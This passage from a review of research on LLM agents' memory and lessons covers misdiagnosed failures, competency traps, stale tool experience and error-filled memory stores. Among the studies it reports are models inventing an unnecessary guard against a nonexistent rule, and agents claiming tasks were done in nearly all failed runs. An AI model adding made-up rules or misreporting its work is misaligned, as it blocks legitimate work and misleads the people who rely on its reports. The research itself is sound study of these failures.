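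Huang and colleagues then showed agents an earlier failure and put them in a situation where they could make a similar mistake. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the repeat in 48.5% of cases when the model had fully diagnosed the earlier failure, and in 37.3% of other cases. Their figures imply that agents avoided the repeat in only about 21% of cases when the model had found the right step but the wrong cause. These are correlations, and some mistakes are probably easier both to diagnose and to avoid, but the results still suggest a limit to the remedy Dixit and colleagues propose. Feedback that points to a failed action tells an agent where to look, but the agent can still get the cause wrong, for example by blaming the sink when the problem is that its hand is full.

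### A guard against a rule that did not exist

All these cases involved a real failure to explain. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, tested what happens when there is no failure. They asked models to improve the software around a game-playing agent by choosing guards, which are programs that check or change the agent's moves. The models read twelve short games on a four-by-four board, with each move labelled legal or illegal. They could choose any of four guards, including one that blocked a "special-rule violation", or none.

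This guard targeted only an illegal form of the chess move castling, one that the game could not normally produce. Wang and colleagues could therefore use a simple program to verify that a set of games gave no reason to add the guard. Each of five models made 12 choices in each main condition.

| What the models saw | Runs that added the guard |
|---|---|
| Legal games without a pattern | 0 of 60 |
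| Legal games in which some squares came up repeatedly | 15 of 60 |
| The same games, with a statement that the rules were complete | 0 of 60 |
| The same games, with an instruction that did not assume failures | 0 of 60 |
| Legal games with moves in one column, on a diagonal or in the corners | 0 of 180 |
| Games with a real violation | 60 of 60 |

In one run, GLM-5.1 saw that an agent had played square B2 three times. It said this broke a rule against playing the same square twice and added a guard against repeats. No such rule existed, and the log marked all three moves as legal.

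The table shows that the error occurred only when three conditions held together. The games had to contain a pattern that resembled a rule from familiar board games, such as the ban on moving to an occupied square. The models had to be unsure whether the game had rules they had not seen. The instruction also had to imply that something had gone wrong, which it did by telling the models that they were looking at "failing games" and should remove the failures. Asking instead for whatever guards the games warranted was enough to stop the error.

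The result helps interpret Nakayashiki's neutral instruction, which might have worked because of its wording or because it gave permission to change nothing. The models in *Phantom Guardrails* could always choose no guard, but they still made the error until Wang and colleagues removed the assumption of failure. This suggests that permission to do nothing is not always enough, though it is only weak evidence because the tasks differ so much.

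Most of the effect comes from GLM-5.1, which added the guard in 11 of its 12 runs. Qwen3.7-Max added it in three, DeepSeek V4 Pro in one, and the other two models never did. Without GLM-5.1, the comparison is 4 of 48 runs against 0 of 48, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. Three models that Wang and colleagues added later made the error in 2 of 36 runs. So the experiment shows that the error can happen and what triggers it in GLM-5.1, but not that it is common among models.

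### Why the guard stays

Wang and colleagues also ran the procedure in rounds. In each round, a model could propose more guards, and a program accepted them if the share of games without a failure did not fall. That share was already 100% and stayed there with the unnecessary guard, so the guard met this condition. Later scores could not provide evidence against the guard either, and the rules of the experiment did not allow removals.

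If the chance of adding the guard in any round is *q*, the chance that it is in place after *k* rounds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The measured *q* was 0.05, which gives 19% after four rounds, close to the observed 11 of 60 sequences (18%). The formula predicts 64% after twenty rounds, which is probably too high because nearly all the guards came from two models and the number of sequences with the guard grew more slowly after the second round (1, 8, 10 and then 11).

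The instruction in these rounds was written without assuming failures, so the earlier conditions don't cover every setting. DeepSeek V4 Flash never added the guard when making a single choice, but added it in five of 12 sequences. Wang and colleagues think that adding guards round after round itself creates pressure to find something to fix.

When a model had to cite a game with a real failure for each guard, and a program checked the citation, the unnecessary guard was never added and the useful ones always were. In a separate experiment that allowed removals, models that simply took a second look removed a useless component 88% of the time. The ban on removals therefore explains much of why the guard was permanent.

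The guard did no damage in this game because it blocked only castling. But GLM-5.1 had chosen it to stop an agent from playing a square twice. If the guard had done that, it would have blocked legal moves, and a score that counted only failures would not have shown the damage.

### Do agents protect themselves?

In organizations, wrong explanations also come from self-interest, as when leaders blame failures on circumstances and their opponents blame the leaders. In a related pattern that psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry, people attribute their own failures to the situation and other people's to character or ability.

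Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested language models for this pattern. GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of failures that each had two plausible causes. In one, an agent asked to "clean up" some code deleted functions that seemed unused. The cause could be the vague request or the agent's failure to ask what it meant. Six models judged each record twice, once with a prompt that told them they had done the work and once as a reviewer. Each time, they had to choose between a fault in the agent and an outside cause.

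Depending on the model and the type of record, 5% to 31% of judgments followed the human pattern, in which the model blamed the situation when it took the role of the actor and blamed the agent when it took the role of the reviewer. The reverse occurred in 1% to 10%. Random inconsistency should produce both patterns about equally often, but the human pattern was more common for every model on both types of record. However, the records had no correct answer and the models had to choose one side, so a small preference could decide a judgment that the models would have hedged if they had been allowed to answer more freely.

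When the failure involved a human user, the most common result was to blame the agent in both roles. GPT-5.1 did so in 94% of cases, and the other models did so in 51% to 83%. This does not look like self-protection, and a company's leaders would seldom accept blame so readily.

Li and colleagues also used question-answering tasks in which the cause of failure was known. Each case had one of three labels: the answer was correct, an earlier stage had not supplied the necessary evidence, or the model had reasoned badly from sufficient evidence. Three models chose the right label in only 34% to 53% of cases. This is a more basic problem than bias, since these models often could not tell bad reasoning from missing evidence.

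*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of self-serving attribution. Pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents chose where to forage in a game in which richer locations were more dangerous. After each round, every agent divided the credit for a harvest or the blame for a capture between itself and its partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents assigned themselves 0.031 more of the credit than of the blame. This model therefore showed the bias, but less than half as strongly as people playing the same game, whose gap was 0.081.

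Neither study stored the explanations as lessons, so neither shows that such a bias affects what an agent does next. Li and colleagues could also reverse a judgment by changing the role in the prompt, whereas a manager who has backed a failed project still has a reputation to defend after changing jobs.

The organizational account therefore fits agents best where it concerns complex causes. An agent that gets one vague reply after thirty actions is much like a firm that cannot tell which of its many decisions lost a customer. Agents also face pressure to find a fault, although it comes from the wording of the task rather than from superiors who want an explanation. The account's political part fits poorly, because these agents have no position to protect and often accept blame that may belong elsewhere. An agent that blames itself too readily may abandon a sound method when the fault lay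 in the request or the materials.

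## Do stored lessons keep agents from finding better methods?

A lesson can be correct and still do harm if it keeps an agent from trying something better. This is a competency trap only if the agent reuses an inferior method, reuse improves its results with that method, and the improvement keeps it from trying a better one. Recent experiments show agents holding on to familiar methods, but none shows all three steps together.

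Improvement with use is the hardest part of a competency trap to establish. An agent with fixed weights can improve only through its memory store, for example by adding a missing check to a written procedure. Suppose an agent exports reports by clicking through a website and keeps refining its notes on the menus. A programming interface would eventually be faster, but the agent's first attempts with it would fail on details such as the login. The agent is in a competency trap if it stays with the website because its refined notes work better than those first attempts would.

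Agents can also keep using a method for simpler reasons. An agent may imitate a stored example without getting any better at the method, or it may not have noticed that the world has changed. A single check would correct the second problem, whereas an agent in a competency trap would have to accept worse results for a while.

### Following past cases

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieve similar past cases and use them as examples. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted a path for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on networked devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

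This correlation alone doesn't show that the agents were copying, because similar tasks usually have similar correct answers. In a more convincing test, the researchers kept the driving agent's retrieved cases but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. The agent's performance immediately improved, so it had been using the content of its examples, including their errors.

The researchers also varied which attempts the agents stored. All versions started with the same 100 or 180 examples.

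| New attempts added to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The last row shows that reuse can improve results without any change in the weights, though the agents improved because they collected more correct examples. They had no rival method to neglect, so the experiment does not show the last step of a competency trap.

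Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting examples that had led to poor results after several uses. When they judged results against correct answers, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. Even with a perfect judge, deletion would not free an agent from a competency trap, because the agent would keep examples of an inferior method that usually works.

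### Stored successes and the wrong tool

In *When Not to Imitate*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a "skill imitation trap". Their skills are short texts drawn from past successes, each stating a goal, a procedure and the required tools. They looked at cases where a retrieved skill resembled the new task but the task required a different tool, or none.

Just before the model named a tool, its score for the most favoured wrong tool exceeded its score for the best acceptable alternative by 7.31 without any skills and by 10.71 with two. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the 3.4 increase in this margin multiplies the odds of the wrong tool over the alternative by about 30.

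However, a margin of 7.31 already means odds of more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong tool. On average, the skills strengthened a preference that was already very strong, and the margin doesn't show how many choices they changed. The margin also depends heavily on the prompt. When Lin and colleagues lengthened the skills with neutral filler or more procedural text, it fell to 6.60 in one case and 5.14 in the other, both below the level without skills.

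The effect on completed tasks was mixed. BFCL is a set of 800 problems that require a model to call the right software functions, and AppWorld is the benchmark of simulated apps.

| Model | BFCL without skills | BFCL with skills | AppWorld without skills | AppWorld with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 29.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.9% | 37.4% | 33.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.5% | 46.8% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
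| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.0% | 53.4% | 35.1% | 53.0% |

Skills lowered the score in only two of the eight comparisons, and the drop for Qwen3-8B was two problems out of 800. The two larger models did better with skills than without, even on the BFCL problems that lack a necessary function, where a misleading skill should do the most damage. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so they had little chance to check a skill before acting on it.

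Despite its name, the skill imitation trap involves only the reuse of stored skills. A program extracted them beforehand from records of earlier runs, and the agents did not improve them through practice. The stored method was meant for a different job, rather than being an inferior way of doing the same one. When Lin and colleagues added notes on when each skill applied and what to avoid, the margin fell to 2.26. So the agents seem to have lacked information about the limits of a skill, which is easier to supply than practice.

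### Can a written skill hold competence?

A competency trap requires stored text to improve an agent's performance, somewhat as practice improves a person's. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that it can. A coding agent running GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 59% of attempts at command-line tasks without stored experience, and in 75% with a skill that a model had distilled from five earlier successes. A skill distilled from five failures reduced success to 52%. The form of the stored text also mattered, because the same five successes stored as a cleaned-up record of steps gave only 45%.

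Jiang and colleagues compared runs with and without skills. In 66% of the skill cases they classified, the skill mainly helped the agent follow a reliable procedure, while in only 4.5% it mainly supplied missing facts. This procedural knowledge is close to what a practised employee has and a new one lacks. But each skill came from a fixed set of attempts, and the researchers did not test whether an agent that kept refining one skill would avoid a better method.

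*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly compact collection of skills and used them often, while GPT-4o accumulated a larger collection and used it less. If this pattern holds generally, more capable models may be more prone to competency traps, because they are better at turning experience into methods worth keeping.

### When a familiar tool changes

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a method that used to be correct stops working. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. If an agent used the old name, the calendar accepted the request and returned the usual confirmation, but stored the event without participants.

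Two groups of agents first completed a task on one version, then received a similar task on either the same version or the other one, without being told of any change. A third group attempted the second task with no earlier experience. Agents could always search the current documentation and read back what the service had stored. Xu and colleagues ran 12,624 episodes with six models across this and related experiments.

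| Where agents could learn the current usage | No experience | Experience with the current version | Experience with the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New field or value, in the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| New field or value, also in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| New meaning of a number, in the documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| New meaning of a number, missing from the documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |

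The last row is the least fair to the experienced agents, because a user had told them what the number meant (for instance, that priority 4 was the highest) and neither the second request nor the documentation corrected this. The beginners relied on their own assumptions, which were often right. The second row is more informative, because the agents could see the new field name in the tool's definition, and about half of the experienced ones still failed. One agent running GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field was missing from the definition but used it anyway, because the tool had accepted it before.

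Experience made most of the agents stop checking the documentation. When the fields appeared only in the documentation, every beginner looked them up before acting. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation, whether or not their experience was still valid. When the documentation was complete, the agent reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

More experience made agents less likely to succeed after the service changed. 46% succeeded after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. When the service had not changed, between 97% and 100% succeeded, however many earlier tasks they had done. The extra repetitions therefore brought almost no improvement, but they made agents check less.

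The failure also occurred when agents kept their experience in notes or scripts. Xu and colleagues tested this with tasks that depended on earlier information, such as who belonged to a user's review panel. Outdated experience lowered the success rate by 53 percentage points when it was in the conversation and by 20 to 30 points when it was in notes or scripts. Agents with outdated experience still succeeded in 47% to 76% of these tasks, compared with 3% to 10% for agents with no experience.

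When the documentation was complete and the tool's definition was current, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded every time despite outdated experience, while MiniMax-M3 succeeded 5% of the time. Qwen3.8-Flash usually made the same initial mistake as the other models, but it always read back the result and corrected it. Across all six models, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old form and then read back the result succeeded. Instructing agents to read back the result raised success from 46% to 91%, but they made more than twice as many model calls as an agent whose experience was still valid. Telling agents that the service had been updated and giving them a new version number raised success only to 50%.

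Agents can also pick up a habit of checking from their history. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written, which included a step to read back the result. Most agents copied that step too, which raised success to 88%. Following experience therefore helps or harms agents depending on which habits the experience contains.

In *Experience Rot*, agents reused a method and, in some conditions, benefited from it while the service stayed the same. The paper does not show a competency trap, because the old method was correct when the agents learned it and the new one required no practice. Beginners used the new method successfully on their first attempt. The experienced agents did not notice that the service had changed. Some students in Audia and colleagues' simulation also kept their old strategy after deregulation, but most of the students seem to have noticed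 the change.

### Persistence without stored lessons

Some of an agent's persistence with a method may come from the model itself, regardless of what the agent stores. Researchers test this by having a model choose repeatedly between two options whose reward probabilities it has to learn.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 make 100 such choices per run. When each option gave a reward a quarter of the time, people divided their choices about equally. At the least random setting, the models chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. After an unrewarded choice, DeepSeek and Gemini switched 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 9%.

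This rigidity did not reduce the models' rewards, because the options were equally good. When one option was rewarded 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models at the same setting chose the better one in 95% to 98% of trials. Their insensitivity to losses contrasts with Nakayashiki's experiment, in which a model could abandon the better tool after writing a lesson about a single failure. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast fits the idea that models change their choices because they are asked to explain a failure, rather than because of the failure itself.

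Rigidity does more harm when the better option changes. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 250 choices between two options. The options' respective chances of winning shifted between 80/20, 50/50 and 20/80 percent, in either a fixed cycle or a random order. The models were told that such changes could occur.

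| | Switched after a loss | Wins, fixed cycle | Wins, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 84 | 118 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21–24% | 120 | 131 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 21–24% | 126 | 136 |

Choosing at random would win 125 times on average, so DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than chance in both conditions. People switched after half of their losses and won 137 times, only slightly more than Gemini-3-Flash in the random order. Rarely switching after a loss can therefore be reasonable, because even the best option lost a fifth of the time.

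Wang and colleagues also report that models kept choosing the formerly best option for much longer after a change than people did, especially when the order was random. That measure probably exaggerates the problem, because in the random order the best option after an even phase can be the same as before it. By the paper's definition, this is true of about a quarter of the phases counted in the measure, and repeating the old choice in those phases is correct.

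Some other models adapt well. In a similar task in *S1CogBench* (2026), three models chose the new best option 83% to 91% of the time by the fifteenth to nineteenth trial after a reversal. Four others still chose it only 43% to 55% of the time, and one chose the same option in all 800 trials.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini-1.5 Flash tended to choose whichever option had paid more in the previous round. This rule matched 78% to 91% of their choices on average, depending on the model and how it received its history, compared with 67% of people's choices. After a rare large loss, the models avoided the risky option once and then mostly went back to it. A learner like this would not stay with one method for long. But Horowitz and Plonsky also showed the models what the other option would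 have paid. This removed one of the main conditions for a competency trap, because the models never had to give up a familiar reward to learn about an alternative.

Except possibly in the *S1CogBench* task, these models had to answer with a single letter, so the results may not carry over to agents that reason before acting. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) report that models trained to reason chose much the same way whether they read a description of the odds or a history of outcomes, while conversational models did not. But reasoning may not make a model explore more. According to *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, it greatly improved the conclusions models drew from evidence but only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to collect.

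### Staying on a dead end

An agent may also keep using an approach that has never worked. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with questions about fictional people and organizations. For one question, the agent had to find which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. The correct path led from the event to a delegation, its leader and the leader's biography. Another path, through the organizing committee, did not lead to the answer.

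Before an agent began, Xiao and Yu inserted a record of ten searches along the dead-end path, or a record of ten searches for irrelevant documents, in the same format and of similar length. The agent could then search or read documents a total of 12 times. Xiao and Yu counted the agent as having changed strategy if at least one search returned mostly documents from the correct path.

Eight of the nine models changed strategy less often after the dead end. The rate fell from 87% to 23.5% for Qwen3-Next and by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points for the other seven, which still changed strategy more than four-fifths of the time. MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected.

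People who persist in this way often want to justify their earlier effort. Xiao and Yu found no sign of this motive in the agents, because attributing the searches in the prompt to the agent rather than to a previous assistant made no detectable difference. The dead-end record may simply have contained names to search for next, whereas the irrelevant record contained no leads. In an exploratory version, the agents performed the unproductive searches themselves, and those that got far enough to change strategy generally did so. None of this is a competency trap, because the dead-end method never produced good results.

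### Agents that stop exploring

*APEX* (2026) comes closest to describing a full competency trap. It uses the term "exploration collapse" for what happens when agents that learn from experience improve early, then settle into a narrow routine and stop discovering different strategies. Average scores can stay high, so developers may not notice. But the paper's description doesn't establish why the agents stop. They might be copying past successes or never thinking of an alternative, and either could happen even if practice hadn't made the old routine better.

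*OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and judged that in 38 the agent had settled too early on a poor strategy. The count covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often settling early worked well. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), people tried more varied strategies from one episode to the next, while agents more often reused what had worked.

A stored failure can also keep an agent from finding a better method. *CaliMem* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that tried rebalancing, saw its score fall and concluded that rebalancing was generally ineffective. The agent read this conclusion before every later decision and did not try rebalancing again, although another configuration might have worked. This is the hot stove effect rather than a competency trap, because it began with a bad result.

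Yet a note about a failure can also encourage exploration. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that had to switch on a red light bulb in a text game. Without memory, it tried and failed to use the bulb in a hallway that had none. With a note about that failure, it went to look in the workshop. The note recorded only what had happened in one place, whereas the other agent had stored a general conclusion about a method.

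### An experiment that could show a full trap

A convincing test would give an agent two methods for the same recurring job and keep both available and unchanged throughout. The methods should be invented, so that the model hasn't encountered either in training. They should also take the same effort to start using and work equally well at first, but one should have more room for improvement as the agent refines its notes.

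Suppose both methods start with a score of 40. Method A can reach 60 and method B can reach 80, and each use of a method closes a fifth of the gap between its current score and its maximum. After ten uses of A, an agent would score about 58 with A and 40 on its first attempt with B. If it switched, it would do worse than an agent that stayed with A for three tasks, and its total score from the switch onward would not overtake the other agent's until the eighth. The test therefore needs many more than eight remaining tasks, and the agent should know how many there are. Otherwise, staying with A could be the sensible choice.

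The researcher would randomly assign agents to practise A on, say, zero, five or twenty tasks and then let them choose freely. Another group would practise B, to confirm that it does become better. In a competency trap, more practice with A would improve results with A, make agents less likely to try B, and leave them with lower scores in the long run than agents that had practised B.

To rule out imitation, the experiment needs another group that completes the same number of tasks with A while the researcher keeps its notes from improving. If these agents avoided B as often as the others, repetition alone would explain the persistence. If they tried B more often, the improvement in A would explain why the other agents avoided it. All groups should start from identical copies of the same agent and memory store.

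## What happens as an agent's lessons accumulate?

Each lesson an agent stores can influence its later episodes, which then produce more lessons. False lessons should lose influence as the store grows if later results expose them, but the agent could get worse with experience if a false lesson leads to more like it.

### Do lessons help overall?

In early reports, accumulated lessons improved agents' performance. Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on 684 WebArena tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, memory raised the agent's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9%, even though the agent judged its own attempts and kept every lesson. Two other models gained 8.3 and 4.6 points. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, from 2026, reports that lessons from single attempts raised success by 7.8% on Gaia2, a benchmark in which agents use apps that hold a person's contacts, files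 and calendar.

Later tests of ReasoningBank showed much smaller gains. Ye and colleagues reran it and Agent Workflow Memory with GPT-5-mini on three sets of web tasks: WebArena, VisualWebArena (also requires agents to interpret images) and SCUBA (uses customer-management software). They ran each version three times. They told the model that wrote the lessons whether each attempt had succeeded, which should have made the lessons more accurate.

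| Tasks and order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default order | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, two shuffled orders | – | 49.1%, 49.8% | 49.8%, 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, default order | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| VisualWebArena, two shuffled orders | – | 52.4%, 52.9% | 56.0%, 56.4% |
| SCUBA, default order | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena. If memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about 23% of such comparisons. With three more runs of each version, the gain was 1.4 points and that percentage fell to 7%, still above the usual 5% significance threshold.

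Ye and colleagues suggest that stronger agents have less to learn from these lessons. Without memory, GPT-5-mini scored 55.3% on the 684 tasks, already above ReasoningBank's original result. But when they switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used in the original test, ReasoningBank raised success only from 49% to 51%. The two tests also used different agent software and a different selection of tasks, and either could have affected the results.

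In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found little benefit from two older memory methods. They tested four models on WebArena, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which succeeded on only a third of the tasks without memory and so had plenty of room to improve. ReasoningBank gained 0.2 to 1.5 points, and Agent Workflow Memory lost 0.2 to 1.9. Song and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which gained 7 to 9 points by comparing several attempts at a task and replacing outdated lessons, but their results for the older methods agree with those of Ye and colleagues.

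Lessons helped more consistently in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026). Agents collected experience on training tasks, then attempted new ones with the store frozen. Agents with stored lessons beat agents without memory by 2 to 20 points in all nine combinations of three text-based environments and three models. Agents that stored trajectories did better still in seven of the nine, although an agent can also recreate an old error from an old trajectory. ExpeL was less dependable. In ALFWorld, it raised success from 72.7% to 96.7% with Gemma-4-31B but lowered it from 29.3% to 7.2% with Llama-4-Scout.

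An agent's scores may rise for reasons other than the content of its lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience in four systems to see whether the agents' behaviour changed. The agents consistently relied on raw trajectories but often ignored or misread condensed lessons. Song and colleagues describe the study as finding that replacing the lessons with meaningless symbols did not consistently reduce success, even in ReasoningBank. Ignoring lessons limits both the benefit of good ones and the harm from false ones.

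### Why the order of tasks may matter

By default, these benchmarks present tasks in numerical order, and Ye and colleagues found that the early tasks tend to be easier. In two of the three sequences they plotted, the agent without memory succeeded on about 75% of the first tasks but on fewer than 40% after about task 150. An agent that learns in this order collects many lessons from successes before it reaches the hard tasks, whereas real users would not sort their requests from easy to hard.

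When Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank scored an average of 4.5 points below the agent without memory. In a shuffled order, GPT-OSS-120B also scored 3.6 points lower with ReasoningBank than without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 1 point lower. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank stayed slightly ahead in both shuffled orders.

Shuffling the tasks might lower WebArena scores even for an agent without memory. Some tasks change the websites, for example by creating a project or editing a product, and this can affect later tasks unless someone restores the sites in between. Ye and colleagues report a single score for the agent without memory and compare every order with it. With GPT-5-mini, both memory methods lost 6 to 9 points on the shop administration and GitLab tasks, where agents make many such changes, but neither scored consistently lower on the forum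 tasks. Interference between tasks could explain this pattern as well as bad lessons could. Running the agent without memory in the shuffled orders would show how much of the loss the lessons caused.

The lessons themselves did have faults. The agent more and more often retrieved lessons that told it to use programming interfaces it could not reach. Other lessons told it to ask the user for confirmation, which the test environment did not allow, so an agent that followed them could wait until its time ran out. In one task, a customer with a jaw-grinding problem wanted to see a helpful product in an online shop. The agent failed because it gave medical advice instead of searching the shop, and it then stored a lesson about collecting a patient's details before giving such advice. In another task, the agent correctly answered that the customer had spent "$0.00", but the scoring program accepted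 only "0". The agent then stored a lesson about looking for purchases made through other accounts.

Ye and colleagues told the model that wrote ReasoningBank's lessons the scoring criteria and whether each click or text entry had worked. They also instructed it to avoid advice that the agent could not follow. Success rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other, and stayed about the same in the default order. They calculated that this recovered 31% of the loss, apparently measured from ReasoningBank's score in the default order. In both shuffled orders, the agent still did worse than it did without memory.

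### How one early accident can spread

If an agent's early lessons influence what it does later, agents that start out identical could come to behave differently. Ye and colleagues found that results varied more between runs with memory than between runs without it in 17 of 24 comparisons, each covering one method and one group of tasks. On GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

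Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation. The 24 comparisons are also not independent, because both methods were compared with the same results without memory. Results from other models are less clear. ReasoningBank increased the variation in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about what chance would produce.

One case shows how runs could diverge. An agent had to check whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour, but the map website did not display a route. The agent took the coordinates of both places from the page's URL and used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. It multiplied the result, about 22 kilometres, by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road, estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes, and answered yes.

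The answer was correct, and the agent stored a lesson that the method was a reliable fallback. The method suits a question with such a wide margin, but it would often give the wrong answer if the question asked for the exact driving time. Whether the agent stored the lesson seemed to depend on chance, such as whether the website loaded. The earlier the lesson was stored, the more often the agent retrieved it in later tasks.

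This resembles path dependence under increasing returns, where each use makes the next more likely. But Ye and colleagues inferred the pattern from how often the word "haversine" appeared in the retrieved lessons. They did not remove the lesson and rerun the later tasks, so its effect on the scores is unknown.

### When the store becomes too large

Song and colleagues followed agents for longer, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a sequence of 450 programming tasks. At intervals they froze the memory store and tested the agent on the first 50 tasks of the sequence and on 50 tasks it had never seen. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank both helped at first. Later, the agent did worse with either one than with no memory on both sets of tasks, and the decline came sooner on the unseen ones. After 400 tasks, the stores held 270 and 665 entries, respectively. The study used one task sequence and one model,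 so the turning point could come much earlier or later with others.

Song and colleagues offer two possible explanations. New entries may crowd out useful old ones, or the agent may keep retrieving false ones. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* reports a test that partly separates the two. When the agent received randomly chosen lessons, success rose until it had about 40 to 60 of them and then fell. Random selection keeps the average quality of the lessons the same at any number, so the number itself must have caused the decline. The agent did better with 20 lessons that a model had chosen for relevance than with any number of random ones.

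Crowding in the prompt can't fully explain ReasoningBank's decline, because ReasoningBank retrieves only the most relevant entries, however large the store is. The entries it retrieved must have become less useful. They could be false, or true but unsuitable for the new task. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) gives evidence of the second problem. Lessons often improved performance on tasks close to the original one but reduced it on tasks just outside the situation where they applied. Broad, vague lessons did more damage than specific ones, and errors could accumulate as the agent wrote more lessons. Choosing lessons by whether they would have helped in the original episode made this worse, because that test cannot show where a lesson stops being valid.

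### A model of a store that fills with errors

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the feedback between an agent and its store in a much simpler setting. The agent repeatedly answers the same question about a fact, such as a financial figure for an invented company. Its store starts with ten records, nine of which give a figure with one wrong digit. At each step, the agent sees eight records drawn at random, answers the question and adds its answer to the store. Nothing is deleted, and nobody tells the agent whether it was right. After 150 steps, the store holds 160 records.

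The false share is the fraction of stored records that are false. The copy probability is the chance that the agent gives a false answer when a certain number of the eight records it receives are false.

The false share starts at 9/10, or 90%. If the agent's first two answers are correct, it falls to 9/11 (82%) and then 9/12 (75%). If both are false, it rises to 10/11 (91%) and then 11/12 (92%). Two runs with Gemma 3 27B began in these two ways, and in both, seven of the agent's first eight records were false. In one run, the agent answered correctly anyway, gave the right figure in 148 of its 150 answers, and finished with a false share of 7%. In the other, it gave a false answer first, never gave the right figure, and finished at 99%.

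Early answers change the share of false records more because the store is still small. If 90% of the records are false, one correct answer lowers that share by about 8 points when the store has 10 records and by 0.6 points when it has 150.

A simple example shows why a store might end up either mostly clean or mostly false. Suppose an agent repeats whatever the majority of its eight records say and picks a side at random when they are tied. In a large store, the chance that its next answer is false is then:

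| False share of the store | Chance that the next answer is false |
|---|---|
| 30% | 13% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 70% | 87% |

When less than half of the stored records are false, the share of false records among the agent's new ones is lower than the share already in the store, so the overall false share tends to fall, and when more than half are false, it tends to rise. A store with a false share near 50% will usually move towards 0% or 100%.

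Real models don't follow the majority this strictly, but their runs ended in a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues ran five models on 44 questions each, starting from a false share of 90%. Of the 220 runs, 39 finished with a false share of 31% or less, 173 finished with 51% or more, and only eight finished in between. The average final share was 79%, but only 18 runs finished within ten points of it.

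To check that the pattern came from copying, Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a biased coin that ignored the store. When the coin gave false answers 30% of the time, 113 of 300 runs finished in a middle range where few real runs did. They also measured each model's copy probabilities on half of the questions and used them to simulate the other half. On average, the simulations predicted the share of runs that would end mostly false to within about 7 or 8 percentage points.

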